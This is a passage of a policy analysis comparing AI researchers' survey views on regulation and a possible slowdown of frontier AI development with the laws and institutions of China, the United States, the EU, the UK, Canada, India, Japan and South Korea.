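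The channel matches an idea that researchers on both sides could support. Gong Ke wanted the two countries to agree on what counts as an AI accident, and Amodei wanted evaluators to report incidents. But scientists could have influenced the talks only indirectly, for example by advising officials beforehand, and the published terms don't show whether they did.

The American companies' new auditors may help with later talks because they partly meet the demand made on Chinese television, but a voluntary audit with no deadline might not satisfy Chinese officials. Singer expects China to oppose a slowdown less if its own companies see more signs of catastrophic risk in their models.

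### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union has the strictest law of the three. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers that meet these duties can still build larger models, so the Act regulates AI development without requiring a slowdown.

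In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying a different part of the Act, the rules on high-risk uses. Rules for systems such as those that screen job applicants could start as late as December 2027 instead of August 2026. Rules for AI built into products that already need safety approval would move from August 2027 to August 2028. The proposal would leave the duties on the most capable models in place.

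The United Kingdom has relied on existing regulators to apply current law to AI in their own fields. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models that companies agree to share. Britain is a useful comparison because it has lighter rules than its neighbours and a large research community.

If stricter law went with stronger support for regulation, researchers in the EU should favour regulation more than researchers in the United Kingdom. The University College London survey is the best available test of this, but it is incomplete because the team hasn't published separate results for the EU. Researchers in the United Kingdom didn't differ substantially from all other respondents on any major issue, but those respondents include Americans and Chinese, whose views could cancel out a European difference.

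The team could complete the test with its existing data. About 1,100 respondents worked in the EU, 940 in the United States and 410 in the United Kingdom. If opinion is evenly divided, samples of this size would let the team detect a gap of about 4.4 percentage points between the EU and the United States, or 5.7 points between the EU and the United Kingdom. The question about whether creators are responsible for their systems' effects would suit the test best. Almost everyone agreed that regulators should consider different groups of people, so answers to that question can't vary much between countries.

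Asking researchers in different countries whether they want "more" regulation would be misleading, because people who want the same rule could give different answers. Suppose a researcher in Paris and another in Texas both want the law to require developers to report serious incidents. The researcher in Paris, where such a law already exists, might answer that regulation is strict enough, while the one in Texas asks for more.

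Other evidence from Europe is mixed. Several European professors signed the 2023 pause letter, and Olle Häggström in Sweden wants AI development to stop. But some of Field and colleagues' interviewees described doubts among researchers in Germany and the United Kingdom about an intelligence explosion. Very few staff at European companies signed the July statement, but it was addressed to the American government.

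The history of the AI Act also suggests that the law was not simply a response to researchers' fears. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, almost two years before the pause letter, mainly to protect people's safety and rights when others use AI. Lawmakers added the duties for general-purpose models later, when researchers' warnings may have had more effect.

### Canada, India, Japan and South Korea

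Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto and Bengio in Montreal, two of the world's best-known supporters of a prohibition on superintelligence, want far stricter limits than Canada has adopted. The Canadian government proposed a general AI law, but the bill lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. Other researchers in Canada may not agree with Hinton and Bengio, and the international surveys give no separate results for them.

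India is better represented in the UCL survey, with around 100 respondents, but their answers haven't been published separately either. With a sample that size, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points if half of the respondents agreed with a statement. That is precise enough to show overwhelming support for a rule, but not to show whether a small majority wanted AI development to slow down.

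Japan and South Korea would be a useful pair for studying how researchers' views relate to policy. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, imposes duties on developers, while Japan's 2025 law mainly promotes AI and relies on cooperation. Because the two countries are close neighbours with strong technology industries, a difference between their researchers' views would be easier to connect to policy than a difference between, for example, India and France. The 2023 AI Impacts survey can't be used for this comparison because its published results treat Asia as a single group.

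### How well governments match their researchers

Policy on regulation seems to match researchers' views more closely in China than in the United States. In the 2023 Chinese survey, over 80% of people who worked on large models wanted mandatory frameworks, and China had binding rules within months. Experts in the United States also wanted more regulation, but their federal government still relies mostly on promises. The two groups may want quite different rules, so the difference between the governments is clearer than the difference between the researchers.

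None of these governments has adopted the slowdown that supporters want. In China, this fits the limited evidence on researchers' views, since more of the people who worked on large models opposed the pause proposed in 2023 than supported it. The gap between researchers and government may be wider in the United States. More than half of the AI researchers in the international survey reported in November 2026 favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but American researchers may have answered differently from the rest.

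Europe is the hardest case to judge because there is little evidence of what its researchers think, although its law is well documented. EU regulation may closely match what they want, or it may go further than they would like.
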